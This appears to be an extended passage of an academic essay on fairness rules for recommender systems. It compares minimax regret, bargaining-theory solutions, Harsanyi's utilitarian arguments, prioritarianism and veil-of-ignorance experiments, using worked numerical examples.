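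Providers can have a claim to be heard without having a claim to equal exposure. *Amplified Speech*, a law review article, argues that speaking to an audience matters for a person's autonomy, but that beyond a certain audience size, additional listeners add little. This supports guaranteeing providers a moderate minimum of exposure rather than the highest possible one. In the test with research papers, users lost little under moderate guarantees and more under higher ones, although longer lists may increase the loss from moderate guarantees. The argument is strongest for people who have something to say. It is harder to see why a seller of phone cases would have a similar claim on shoppers' attention, though sellers may have other claims, such as fair treatment by a platform they depend on for income.

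A guarantee can lower total welfare even when providers' interests are counted. In the example with films A and B, the guarantee lowers users' welfare by 80 units and moves 20 views from A's maker to B's. If a view is worth the same to both makers, their gains and losses cancel out, and the combined welfare of users and providers falls by 80. The guarantee raises combined welfare only if B's maker gains over 80 units more from its first 20 views than A's maker loses from giving up its last 20.

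## Is minimising the maximum regret an egalitarian rule?

An egalitarian rule makes people equal in some respect. Minimising the maximum regret equalises users' losses where possible, so that everyone falls equally far short of their own best outcome. But users with equal losses can still differ greatly in how well off they are.

Suppose Dana and Eli share an account on a streaming service whose home screen has ten slots. Each documentary adds 4 units to Dana's utility and nothing to Eli's. Each comedy adds 1 unit to Eli's utility and nothing to Dana's. Without recommendations, Dana would have 5 units and Eli 15, so Dana can reach at most 45 and Eli at most 25. Each cell below lists Dana's figure first.

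| What the platform equalises | Documentaries / comedies | Utility | Gain over no recommendations | Loss against own best | Share of possible gain | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 4 / 6 | 21 / 21 | 16 / 6 | 24 / 4 | 40% / 60% | 42 |
| Gain | 2 / 8 | 13 / 23 | 8 / 8 | 32 / 2 | 20% / 80% | 36 |
| Share of possible gain | 5 / 5 | 25 / 20 | 20 / 5 | 20 / 5 | 50% / 50% | 45 |
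| Loss (minimax regret) | 8 / 2 | 37 / 17 | 32 / 2 | 8 / 8 | 80% / 20% | 54 |
| Nothing (utilitarian rule) | 10 / 0 | 45 / 15 | 40 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 100% / 0% | 60 |

Minimax regret leaves Dana with more than twice Eli's utility. Of the four ways to equalise, it comes closest to the utilitarian outcome, because Dana has the most to lose and also gets the most out of each slot. Equalising gains has the opposite effect, giving Dana only two documentaries because she gains as much from them as Eli does from eight comedies.

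### Four kinds of equality in bargaining theory

Economists have studied these rules as solutions to bargaining problems, in which people divide the benefits of cooperating. A bargaining problem specifies what each party would get without an agreement and the most each could hope for. Han and colleagues apply the theory to groups that have to share one predictive model. A group's utility increases as the model's errors for that group decrease. Without an agreement, the groups get a simple baseline prediction. The most a group could hope for is the best model for that group alone.

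On a platform, users take the place of groups. With d(u) for user u's utility under the baseline, the four solutions are:

- *Rawlsian*: maximise the lowest U(u), as under the maximin rule.
- *Egalitarian*: maximise the lowest gain, U(u) − d(u).
- *Equal-loss*: minimise the largest regret, B(u) − U(u). Chun proposed this solution in 1988, and it is the minimax-regret rule.
- *Kalai-Smorodinsky*: maximise the lowest share of the possible gain, (U(u) − d(u)) / (B(u) − d(u)).

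In this vocabulary "egalitarian" means equal gains, so minimax regret is a rival of the egalitarian solution.

Han and colleagues compare the solutions by the axioms, or general principles, that each satisfies. All are symmetric, meaning that swapping the parties' names only swaps their outcomes. The table shows where they differ, assuming that the Rawlsian, egalitarian and equal-loss solutions can achieve exact equality. It includes the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the gains.

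| Solution | Same choice if one party's units change? | Keeps everyone at or above the baseline? | Can new options hurt a party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawlsian | No | Not always | No |
| Egalitarian | No | Yes | No |
| Equal-loss | No | Not always | Only if they raise someone's best |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, two parties | Yes | Yes | Only if they raise the other party's best |
| Nash | Yes | Yes | Yes |

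The Rawlsian, egalitarian and equal-loss solutions also guarantee only weak efficiency, meaning that no alternative would help everyone, but one might still help some people and hurt nobody. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution rules out such an alternative when there are two parties. Roth proved in 1979 that with three or more parties, no solution can combine full efficiency, symmetry, independence of units and the Kalai-Smorodinsky guarantee about new options. The usual repair is to apply leximin to the shares and accept a weaker guarantee about new options.

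Han and colleagues suggest that designers first decide which axioms matter most in their setting, and do not claim that one solution is best everywhere. A designer who wants new options never to hurt anyone would choose equal gains, while one who doubts that the parties' units are comparable would choose equal shares.

### Equal losses can leave a group below the baseline

To show why they prefer equal shares, Han and colleagues predict workers' incomes from their ages, using the 2018 American Community Survey. The baseline predicts the same average income for everyone. In North Dakota, using age improves predictions about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers, but the same straight line has to predict income from age for both groups.

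Under minimax regret, non-white workers get 82% of their possible improvement, while white workers end up worse off than under the baseline by 74% of their own possible improvement. With equal shares, each group gets 57% of its possible improvement.

If the possible improvement is set at 1 unit for white workers and 10 for non-white workers, minimax regret leaves each group about 1.8 units short of its possible improvement. Non-white workers still gain 8.2 units, but white workers end up about 0.74 below the baseline. The shared line is so steep that a model that ignored age would predict white workers' incomes better.

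In these units, however, white workers gain about 1.3 from a move to equal shares and non-white workers lose 2.5. If a unit of error matters equally in both groups, and the two groups count equally, minimax regret gives the better total. An argument for equal shares therefore has to claim either that a shared model should leave no group worse off than the baseline, or that equal reductions in error are not equally valuable to the two groups.

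North Dakota is also an extreme case. Han and colleagues examined 400 combinations of state, grouping and predictive feature, and the groups' possible improvements differed by more than a factor of two in 26% of these and were roughly equal in 27%. In Hawaii, where age is about 3.5 times as useful for white workers as for non-white workers, minimax regret gave white workers 78% of their possible improvement and non-white workers 24%, so neither group fell below the baseline. When the model used four features instead of one, the ratio between the groups' possible improvements in North Dakota fell from about ten to about three.

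A user ends up below the baseline whenever their regret exceeds their possible gain. If recommendations could improve someone's evening by at most 1 unit, a regret cap of 5 units would let the platform make that evening 4 units worse than it would have been without them. Herrero and Marco Gil (1992) pointed out this flaw in the equal-loss solution in *A note on the equal-loss principle for bargaining problems*. In *Individually rational equal loss principle for bargaining problems* (1992), they proposed a modified version that leaves nobody below the baseline. A platform could do the same by adding the constraint U(u) ≥ d(u) for every user.

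### Gains and losses cannot both be equal

A designer might hope to satisfy both principles by giving two groups equal average gains and equal average regrets. Simple arithmetic usually makes this impossible. For each person,

(U − d) + (B − U) = B − d,

so gain plus regret equals possible gain. Averaging this within each group and subtracting one group's averages from the other's gives

gap in gains + gap in regrets = gap in possible gains.

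The right-hand side does not depend on the allocation, so both gaps on the left can be zero only if the two groups could gain equally on average. Dana can gain 30 units more than Eli, and in every row of the table the two gaps add up to 30. For example, when the platform equalises utility, Dana gains 10 units more than Eli and loses 20 more.

Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, prove this identity for scarce public services, with each person's least useful service as the baseline. They also prove that comparing gains and comparing regrets can favour different groups. Suppose group 1 has more to gain on average, and some policies give larger gains to group 1 while others give larger gains to group 2. By applying one policy to a random part of the population and another to the rest, a planner can produce any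 gap in gains between the two extremes. One such mixture gives group 1 a lead in gains that is smaller than its lead in possible gains, so group 1 also has larger regrets.

Mashiat and colleagues found this contradiction in the records of 3,375 homeless households in one metropolitan area between 2007 and 2014. Caseworkers had assigned each household to an emergency shelter, a rented home for six months, or supported housing for up to two years. The researchers measured a service's utility as the estimated probability that the household would not need homeless services again within two years.

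The choice of service mattered more for households without children, whose best service had a success probability 0.07 higher on average than their worst, against 0.04 for households with children. Households without children gained 0.013 more under the actual assignment, but their regret was also 0.016 higher. These two differences add up to 0.029, which matches the 0.03 difference in possible gains apart from rounding. The assignment therefore favoured households without children when judged by gains, but those with children when judged by regret. The pattern was the same for Black and White men, as Black men gained 0.02 more than White men and had 0.009 more regret.

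These gaps are only one or two percentage points, and they depend on a statistical model's estimates of how households would have fared in services they never received. They are weak evidence about which households the system served better. But the caseworkers did not design their assignments to make the two measures disagree, so the contradiction can arise in practice.

Using ratios instead of differences does not remove the conflict. In one simulation by Mashiat and colleagues, 3,000 people compete for 3,000 places in three services, and one group gets more out of every service. The allocation with the highest total favours that group when measured by gains, regrets or the ratio of utility to the worst outcome, but favours the other group when measured by the ratio of utility to the best outcome.

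### Whose units?

As the three-user example showed, minimax regret depends on the scale of each person's utilities, just as total welfare does. *FairFRESH*, the study of food recommendations for households, gives an example where two people each receive one of two foods, say rice and beans. The first person gets 0.1 units of utility from rice and 0.3 from beans, and the second gets 0.2 from rice and 0.5 from beans. The table shows what happens when the first person's utilities double.

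| | First person gets rice | First person gets beans |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Largest regret | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Product of utilities | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Total after doubling | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Largest regret after doubling | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Product after doubling | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The utilitarian and minimax-regret rules both give the first person rice before the doubling and beans after it. Maximising the Nash product gives that person beans in both cases, because doubling one person's utilities doubles every product. Equalising people's shares of their possible gain would also leave the choice unchanged, since the doubling doubles both a person's gain and their possible gain.

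The effect can be large. In 100 simulated households of four, doubling a random member's numbers changed 35% of the utilitarian assignments and raised that member's true utility by 16%. Under the maximin rule, a member gains by understating. Halving the numbers changed 41% of assignments and raised the member's utility by 13%. Under the Nash method, at most 1.5% of assignments changed, and the member gained almost nothing. This can matter even when nobody lies, because a model may give more confident scores to people with longer histories, as *FairFRESH* notes.

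But ignoring the scale also discards information. If the first person really enjoys both foods twice as much as before, the Nash product and equal shares still give the same allocation. According to *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012), bargaining theory is divided on this. In the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, utilities are numbers without concrete meaning, while in the egalitarian, utilitarian and equal-loss solutions they are real quantities, such as willingness to pay. A designer who rejects total welfare because people's utilities are not comparable therefore has the same reason to reject minimax regret.

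With two people, equal shares are a compromise between equal gains and equal losses. Rachmilevitch (2011), in *Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, proposes that each person should get at least the smaller of what equal gains and equal losses would give them. That minimum is 13 units for Dana and 17 for Eli, and equal shares give them 25 and 20. Rachmilevitch proves that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the only one that always meets this requirement without depending on units. With three or more people, no solution does both, so a platform with millions of users cannot use this compromise.

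### Losses as complaints

One reason to care about what someone could have had comes from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who holds that an act is wrong if any principles that permitted it could reasonably be rejected by someone. People might reject a principle because it leaves them badly off or because they would lose a great deal under it. On one interpretation of Scanlon, the *Complaint Model*, a person's complaint grows with both how badly off they are and how much they lose, and the right choice is the one that minimises the largest complaint.

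Voorhoeve, in *Should Losses Count*, illustrates the appeal of minimax regret with a council that can either improve a park for Bob or remove a wall that blocks Ann's view of the sea. With the park, Ann has a well-being of 49 and Bob 52. Without the wall, Ann has 79 and Bob 48. The maximin rule favours the park, because the worse-off person then has 49 rather than 48. Ann could fairly object that she would give up 30 units so that Bob, who is comfortable either way, could gain 4. Minimax regret favours removing the wall, because the largest regret is then Bob's 4 units rather than Ann's 30.

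Now suppose Bob is destitute, with 4 units if the council improves the park and 0 if it removes the wall. Ann's possible loss is still 30 and Bob's is still 4, so minimax regret still selects removing the wall. The Complaint Model can disagree. In Voorhoeve's version, a complaint is the square root of the person's best well-being minus the square root of their actual well-being, so a unit counts for more to someone who has little. Ann's complaint against improving the park is 1.9 in both cases. Bob's complaint against removing the wall is 0.3 when he is comfortable and 2 when he is destitute, so in the second case the council should improve the park under this version.

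This defence therefore supports weighting losses by how badly off people are, which plain minimax regret does not do. How much the weighting matters depends on the case. With the square-root formula, Dana would still get about 7.4 of the ten slots if the platform could divide them.

Bargaining theory offers a separate argument. *Axiomatizations of the equal-loss and weighted equal-loss bargaining solutions* (2017) derives the two-person equal-loss solution from four axioms. One of them, concavity, means roughly that when people may face either of two problems, agreeing in advance leaves them at least as well off on average as waiting to see which one arises. This property is attractive for a platform whose catalogue keeps changing, but the equal-gains solution has it too.

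### Expensive tastes

Suppose Dana becomes a connoisseur, and each documentary is worth 9 units to her instead of 4. Her best possible utility rises from 45 to 95. Under minimax regret, she now gets nine of the ten slots instead of eight, which gives her 86 units and Eli 16. If the platform equalised utility instead, she would get only two slots, and she and Eli would have 23 units each.

Eli loses a slot because Dana has learned to enjoy documentaries more. A utilitarian can accept this because her extra enjoyment raises the total. Someone who adopted minimax regret to protect people who have less will find it harder to accept. Equal shares avoid the problem by keeping Dana at five slots, but they ignore how much she enjoys them.

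### Worse at every rank

Voorhoeve's main objection is that minimising the largest complaint can make every position in society worse. In his example, 900 people on the coast of a circular island have a disease that steadily worsens until it is treated. A doctor can drive round the island in only one direction, but can join the coastal road at either of two points. On the first route, person 1 gets treatment on day 1, person 2 on day 2, and so on up to person 900 on day 900. On the second, person 900 gets treatment on day 2, person 1 on day 3, and so on up to person 899 on day 901.

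If the doctor takes the first route, person 900 waits 898 days longer than necessary. If the doctor takes the second, each of the other 899 people waits 2 days longer than necessary. Minimising the largest loss therefore favours the second route. But the waits then run from 2 to 901 days instead of from 1 to 900, so the person at each rank, from worst-off to best-off, waits a day longer than the person at that rank on the first route. Inequality is no lower, because the gaps between people are the same.

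A defender could reply that losses fall on people rather than ranks, and that person 900 would lose almost 900 days of health to save everyone else two days each. That complaint is serious but not egalitarian, because somebody has to be last on either route.

Adding up the complaints would avoid this result, because 899 losses of 2 days total 1,798 days, more than 898. But minimising the sum of regrets is the same as maximising total welfare. If complaints from the badly off count for more, adding them up leads instead to *prioritarianism*, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. Voorhoeve argues that any version of the model that adds up complaints either remains open to his objection or turns into prioritarianism.

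Parfit (2003) objects more generally to considering people's complaints only one at a time. Doing so can favour a larger benefit to one person over smaller but more urgent benefits to many people who are worse off. Minimax regret does this in the earlier example with twelve users, where it favours one well-served user over nine who get nothing.

### Benchmarks that nobody would choose

Regret also depends on policies that the platform would never adopt. In the earlier example with users A, B and C, removing policy P changed the regrets under Q. Removing an option also changes the choice in an example of Voorhoeve's, where the numbers already include any extra weight for the badly off.

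| | Ann | Bob | Charlize | Largest loss, all three options available | Largest loss, only VI and VII available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option V | 8 | 4 | 4 | 3 | n/a |
| Option VI | 6 | 6.5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Option VII | 4.5 | 7 | 7 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

With all three options available, minimax regret selects VI. If V is removed, it selects VII, although V was not chosen before and VI and VII are unchanged. The choice changes because the best Ann can get falls from 8 to 6, which reduces her regret under VII. Equal shares can change in the same way because they also depend on the best each person can get, but rules based only on utility levels, or on gains over a fixed baseline, cannot change in this way.

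The economist Bertil Tungodden argues that such reversals make the Complaint Model irrational. Given two options at a time, it favours VI over V, VII over VI and V over VII. Voorhoeve replies that this begs the question. If losses matter morally, then choosing V over VI is a different act from choosing V over VII, because different people lose different amounts. He thinks the model is only inconvenient, since one has to compare all the options at once.

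That reply is persuasive when the person complaining could really have had the unused option, but weaker when providing it would have made everyone else worse off. Suppose a platform adds an opera channel with three fans, finds that it can keep the channel only by giving thousands of people worse recommendations, and lets it close. The three fans' best possible utility is now higher, so their regret is larger, and under minimax regret they have a stronger claim on the platform's other recommendations than they had before the channel existed.

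A narrower benchmark would avoid this. In Rachmilevitch's bargaining model, every feasible outcome gives each person at least what they would get without an agreement, so nobody's best outcome depends on pushing others below that level. Neither Han and colleagues nor Mladenov and colleagues restrict the benchmark this way. If a platform did, and took its recommendations from before the opera channel as the baseline, the fans' best outcome would no longer include a channel that thousands of others had to support.

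Choosing the baseline is then a separate moral decision. Han and colleagues recommend a simple default that the designer fixes in advance, and they warn against using a model that already embodies a compromise between groups. A platform's existing recommendations may embody such a compromise. If they neglect niche users, a benchmark that protects everyone else's current position would make the niche users' regret look small.

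## In what sense is a welfare-maximising allocation fair?

Mladenov and colleagues call the outcomes of their policies "fairer in a utilitarian sense", by which they mean that an outcome is fair if it maximises users' average welfare once providers have stopped leaving. Demographic groups and diversity of content matter only through their effect on that average. This makes the welfare-maximising policy fair by definition, so convincing someone who doubts that fairness and welfare are the same thing would take a further argument.

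Mladenov and colleagues argue, in part, that maximising welfare keeps more of the providers that niche users depend on than the myopic policy does. Whether a provider stays depends on how much its presence adds to users' welfare, whether its audience is mainstream or niche. They concede that this approach may not always be appropriate, and add that their matching method could serve other principles.

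The comparison supports the claim only where niche users gain. In the earlier example where a tenth of visits came from a minority, the minority's only good provider left under the policy with the highest total welfare. Anyone who calls that outcome fair too has to explain why adding up utilities is fair to the people who lose by it.

### Harsanyi's arguments for the sum

The best-known explanations come from the economist John Harsanyi. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* lists three arguments for the summing part of utilitarianism, two of which are especially relevant here.

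Harsanyi's *impartial observer* has to rank outcomes without knowing whose life they will lead. The argument has three premises:

- The observer has the same chance of being each person.
- The observer would have that person's tastes, so an outcome is worth as much to the observer as it is to that person.
- The observer chooses rationally under uncertainty, which means choosing the highest expected utility.

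With n users, a policy π is then worth

(1/n) × sum of U(u, π) over all users u

to the observer. This is total welfare divided by n, so the observer chooses the policy with the highest total. In the example with users A, B and C, policy P is worth 18/3 = 6, R is worth 5.33 and Q is worth 5. The observer picks P and accepts a one-in-three chance of getting nothing. In the example with twelve users, where user 3 loses 8ε so that nine others gain ε each, the observer has nine chances in twelve of gaining ε and one in twelve of losing 8ε. The expected gain is ε/12, so the observer approves the move.

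John Rawls used a similar device, the *veil of ignorance*, but reached a different conclusion. He denied that people behind the veil have any basis for judging how likely they are to occupy each position, and argued that they would protect themselves against the worst one. A defender of Harsanyi can answer that assigning equal chances is a way of being impartial, not a guess about the facts, since unequal chances would give some people more weight than others.

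Harsanyi's *aggregation theorem* does not rely on a veil of ignorance. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato considers individuals who rank lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. Each individual's ranking satisfies the standard axioms of rational choice, so a utility function exists whose expected value is higher for the lotteries that person prefers. A planner's ranking satisfies the same axioms, and the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. It follows that the planner ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. If the planner must also prefer one lottery to another whenever someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other, all the weights are positive. Equal weights require the further assumption that the utilities are on a common scale and nobody matters more than anyone else.

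The premises rule out any concern for equality, as a coin toss shows. Suppose policy X gives one user 4 units and another user nothing, policy Y does the reverse, and policy Z gives each of them 2. If the platform tosses a coin between X and Y, each user expects 2 units, so both are indifferent between the coin toss and Z, and the planner must be too. But a planner who treats the two users alike values X and Y equally, and so values the coin toss as much as X. X is therefore as good as Z, even though X leaves one user with nothing.

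*Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* says there is a lot of room for debate about the theorem's assumptions, but none about whether its conclusion follows from them. The economist Peter Diamond challenged one of the assumptions in 1967. Suppose allocation X favours one user, allocation Y favours another, and the planner considers X and Y equally good. Tossing a coin to choose between them seems fairer than imposing X, because it gives both users a chance, yet a planner who satisfies the axioms has to regard the coin toss and X as equally good.

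Another objection concerns the word "utility", which in the theorem means a number inferred from a person's choices between gambles. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi never connected this number with well-being, so utilitarianism does not follow even if the planner must add up such numbers. A comment on *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* summarises the dispute. Nebel describes a reply by the philosopher John Broome, who suggests that the theorem shows how to compare people's well-being. On this view, when we judge that a benefit to one person counts as much as a benefit to another, we also set the scale on which the two can be added.

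This objection matters in practice for recommenders because a platform's numbers are usually predicted match scores, and Harsanyi's arguments support adding those scores only if they also describe how users choose under risk. One test is whether a user would be indifferent between a recommendation that scores 5 for certain and an even chance of one that scores 10 or one that scores 0. Many people would presumably prefer the certain 5. If so, the scores have to be converted before they are added. Taking square roots, for example, makes P worth 3.16 + 2.83 + 0 = 5.99 and Q and R worth about 6.69 each, with R very slightly ahead, so the observer who accepted P's one-in-three chance of nothing would now reject it.

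### When the sum favours people who have little

Converting scores in this way assumes *diminishing returns*, which make the utilitarian rule favour more equal allocations. Suppose two users, Gita and Hal, share a screen with ten slots, and n good slots give a user √n units of utility. The first slot adds 1 unit and the tenth adds 0.16, so an extra slot adds more utility for whichever user has fewer.

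| Slots for Gita / Hal | Total if both get √n | Total if Gita gets 2√n | Utilities of Gita / Hal in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 3.16 | 6.32 | 6.32 / 0 |
| 8 / 2 | 4.24 | 7.07 | 5.66 / 1.41 |
| 5 / 5 | 4.47 | 6.71 | 4.47 / 2.24 |
| 2 / 8 | 4.24 | 5.66 | 2.83 / 2.83 |

If two users are alike and have diminishing returns, an equal split gives the highest total welfare. Mladenov and colleagues rely on this tendency when they say they generally expect high individual utility to emerge under diminishing returns. Their simulations are consistent with it, since maximum regret was lowest when returns diminished most steeply.

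The tendency weakens when users get different amounts of utility from the same number of recommendations. If Gita gets twice as much as Hal from any number of slots, an equal split leaves her with twice his utility. Maximising the total widens this gap by giving her eight slots, which leaves her with four times his utility.

Rates can differ for reasons unrelated to how much a user deserves. The catalogue may suit Gita's tastes better, or she may have more free time. The platform may also have more data on her. If it has little data on Hal, its predictions for him will be mediocre, and he will appear to gain little from good recommendations.

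### Sen, Rawls and Parfit

Sen used this difference between people to object to utilitarianism in *On Economic Inequality* (1973). In his example, a person with a disability gets half as much utility as someone else from any given income. The utilitarian rule gives this person less income, although they would be worse off even with an equal share. Sen proposed that someone who is worse off than another person at every level of income should get more income than that person. By that principle, Hal should get more than five slots. If he gets eight, he and Gita have 2.83 units each, and the total is 20% below its maximum.

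A utilitarian can reply that every slot moved from Gita to Hal beyond the welfare-maximising split lowers her welfare by more than it raises his. If the catalogue serves Hal badly, it would be better to find content he likes than to fill his screen with things he hardly enjoys. This is good advice if the platform can follow it, but it doesn't help the people Sen had in mind, whose low rates have causes the platform cannot change.

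In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls objects that utilitarianism treats a society as if it were one person. Someone may sensibly accept a dull evening for the sake of two good ones, because the same person has all three. When a platform moves from Q to P, A gains 4 units, B gains 3 and C loses 4. Total welfare rises by 3, but nobody compensates C for the loss.

The usual reply is that adding up benefits doesn't require merging people. C's 4 units count as much as A's, and the sum shows only that more was gained than lost. A rule against adding up benefits to different people would also let one person block improvements for any number of others, as user 3 could in the twelve-user example. This reply shows that some adding up is hard to avoid, but it doesn't answer the complaint about compensation. A platform could partly remedy that complaint by giving C better recommendations on other evenings.

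It is less clear that Rawls's own principle condemns P. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes it as requiring that social and economic inequalities be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society". Rawls meant this for a society's basic institutions, and scholars disagree about whether private companies are among them. The principle also concerns goods such as income and opportunities, not how much someone enjoys a film. Most of Rawls's argument for maximin does not carry over to the utilities of a film service's users.

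Derek Parfit's lecture *Equality or Priority?* sets out prioritarianism, or the priority view, which still adds up benefits but gives more weight to those that go to the worse-off. This weighting is separate from diminishing returns, which mean that a tenth good film adds less utility than a first. Under the priority view, a unit of utility itself counts for less if it goes to someone who already has a lot. The view does not value equality for its own sake, so it gives no reason to make the better-off worse off when nobody gains.

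*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives a simple version, which multiplies the utility of the worst-off group by a factor k greater than 1 before adding up the groups' utilities. If each user is treated as a group, P scores 18, R scores 14 + 2k and Q scores 11 + 4k. P is best when k is below 1.75, Q is best when k is above 1.75, and R is never best. A platform would therefore give up P only if it counted C's utility more than 1.75 times as heavily as A's or B's.

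Utilitarians object that such weights can override what a person wants even when nobody else is affected. Suppose a user prefers an even chance of 9 units or nothing (4.5 on average) to 4 units for certain. Someone who weights utilities by taking square roots values the gamble at 1.5 and the certain 4 units at 2, so they withhold the gamble the user prefers. A supporter of priority can avoid this by weighting each person's expected utility instead of the utility they end up with. But then a user who had good prospects and ended up with nothing gets no extra weight.

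These objections apply very differently to the two test cases. In the twelve-user example, nine people have nothing, and user 3, whose loss makes their gain possible, remains better off than any of them. The priority view therefore supports the move more strongly than the utilitarian rule does, and Sen's concern for the badly off also supports it. The only objection is the size of user 3's loss, which is the kind of complaint that minimax regret addresses. Under P, the person who loses is the one with least. The utilitarian rule supports both because it takes into account how much people gain and lose but not how much they have.

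### Equal weights and unequal results

Much of the disagreement comes from using "fair" in two senses. It can describe a procedure that gives everyone's interests the same weight, or a result, judged by what people end up with. Maximising total welfare is fair in the first sense. If A and C exchanged all their utilities, the platform would calculate the same totals and choose the same policy, so C gets nothing under P because of the users' utilities, not because of who C is.

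That is a virtue, and the myopic policy arguably lacks it, because the later losses it ignores fall mostly on niche users. But the maximin and minimax-regret rules, the Nash product and the priority view also treat users alike in this sense, so a defence of the total in particular also needs Harsanyi's premises about risk.

Giving everyone's welfare equal weight would lead to roughly equal results if the losses fell on different people each time. In the model of Mladenov and colleagues, the same person can lose every time, because the best policy repeats one matching in every epoch. Moving User 3 causes the smallest loss, so User 3 gives up 8ε in each epoch. Harsanyi's observer judges an allocation as if a lottery will decide which person they become, but the platform holds that lottery only once rather than in every epoch.

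Judith Masthoff makes a similar point about adding up ratings in *Group modeling*, an early study of how a television could choose programmes for several viewers at once. A viewer with minority tastes might always lose out, and this is more likely in a larger group, where one person's ratings hardly affect the average. Having users take turns at losing out would help, but it usually lowers total welfare, because some turns fall to people who lose more than others would. If two users would lose exactly the same amount, taking turns doesn't change the total, so sharing the loss and leaving it all with one of them are equally good under the utilitarian rule.

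The phrase "fairer in a utilitarian sense" is therefore defensible if it describes how the platform treats users' interests. Whether the results are fairer depends on the case, particularly on whether the users who gain had less to begin with.

### What people choose behind a veil of ignorance

Political scientists have tested Harsanyi's and Rawls's predictions about what impartial people would choose. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports experiments with groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland. The students learned about four principles for distributing income, took a test on them and practised with small payments. Each group then discussed the principles and tried to agree on one. The North American groups could talk for as long as they liked, while the experimenters in Poland asked groups to vote after five minutes. In the basic version, the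 experimenters then picked an income distribution that fitted the group's principle and assigned each student to an income class at random, so the students chose a principle without knowing which class they would be in.

One of the practice problems shows how the principles differ. The averages below assume that each of the five classes is equally likely.

| Distribution | Yearly incomes, from highest to lowest class | Average | Lowest |
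|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,000, $27,000, $24,000, $13,000, $12,000 | $21,600 | $12,000 |
| 2 | $28,000, $22,000, $20,000, $17,000, $13,000 | $20,000 | $13,000 |
| 3 | $31,000, $24,000, $21,000, $16,000, $14,000 | $21,200 | $14,000 |
| 4 | $21,000, $20,000, $19,000, $16,000, $15,000 | $18,200 | $15,000 |

Maximising the average selects distribution 1, and maximising the lowest income selects distribution 4. Maximising the average subject to a floor of $13,000 selects distribution 3. Its average is nearly the highest, and its lowest income is only $1,000 below that of distribution 4. The fourth principle limited the difference between the highest and lowest incomes.

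Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, one maximised the lowest income and ten maximised the average. About three in four chose the highest average income with a floor on individual income, the favourite in all four locations. The floors averaged between about $10,300 and $11,300 in the three North American locations and $19,700 in Poland. Students defended the floor by saying that nobody should starve and that people at the bottom need a chance to get out. They opposed a ceiling because it would limit how much people could earn, and some worried that too high a floor would weaken the incentive to work. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) had already described the floor principle as "overwhelmingly preferred". In a review of later laboratory experiments with real payments, Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger (2020) also name it as the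 most popular choice.

This is strong evidence that people reject maximin for incomes when a compromise is available. It is weaker evidence against Harsanyi, because the students were distributing money, not utility. If utility grows with the logarithm of income, distribution 3 also has the highest total utility of the four, so a utilitarian who believes in diminishing returns could vote with the majority. The philosopher Richard Hare, whom Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote, compared a floor to fire insurance, which people buy to rule out a calamity, not to make the worst case as good as possible.

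*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the two explanations. The researchers asked 300 people, chosen to represent the UK population, to make two kinds of choice about life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. In one, participants decided whether to risk their own life satisfaction on an uncertain medical treatment. In the other, they compared societies with different averages and levels of inequality, without knowing their own place in them. Most were averse to risk in their own lives, and they were more averse to inequality in society. The results were unrelated to political views.

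Harsanyi's observer would treat the two choices alike, because inequality behind the veil is only a risk to oneself. If people care about inequality beyond the risk to themselves, diminishing returns cannot fully explain their choices, and the priority view or a concern for equality describes them better. However, the choices were hypothetical, and a medical gamble may evoke different feelings from a comparison of societies, so some of the difference could come from how the researchers framed the questions.

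### Choosing a rule for an AI assistant

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) applies the question to help from an AI assistant instead of incomes. In five online studies with 2,508 participants, each person joined a group of four that harvested trees from separate fields, some dense and some sparse. Each participant chose a principle for the assistant, either to help the players with the worst fields or to collect as many trees as possible for the group. The assistant collected more in dense fields, so maximising the harvest meant helping players who were already ahead. As in Sen's objection, the people who have least also gain least from the help.

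In four of the five studies, participants who did not know their own field when they chose were more likely to help the worst-off than those who did. Their odds of doing so were between 2.2 and 9.3 times as high. In the second study, which had 890 participants, the odds were 2.6 times as high, enough to turn an even split into a majority of about 72%.

The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off kept that choice even though it was now against their interests, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Only 29% of those who had chosen the largest harvest behind the veil kept that choice when it was against their interests.

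Participants' attitudes to risk explained little of what they chose behind the veil. Whether they mentioned fairness when explaining their choice predicted it much better, accounting for about 51% of the variation in the first study, against 6.5% for attitudes to risk. This comparison somewhat overstates the role of fairness, because people gave their explanations after choosing, and those who had just helped the worst-off had an obvious reason to call their choice fair. The effect of the veil also disappeared in the study that labelled the principles "A" and "B" and showed them only as charts, so the effect may depend on describing one option as help for the disadvantaged.

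These results seem to contradict those of Frohlich and Oppenheimer, whose students almost never put the worst-off first. The most likely reason for the difference is that participants could choose only between favouring the worst-off and maximising the total, so anyone who wanted a guaranteed minimum had to pick whichever option was closer. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing mixed principles.

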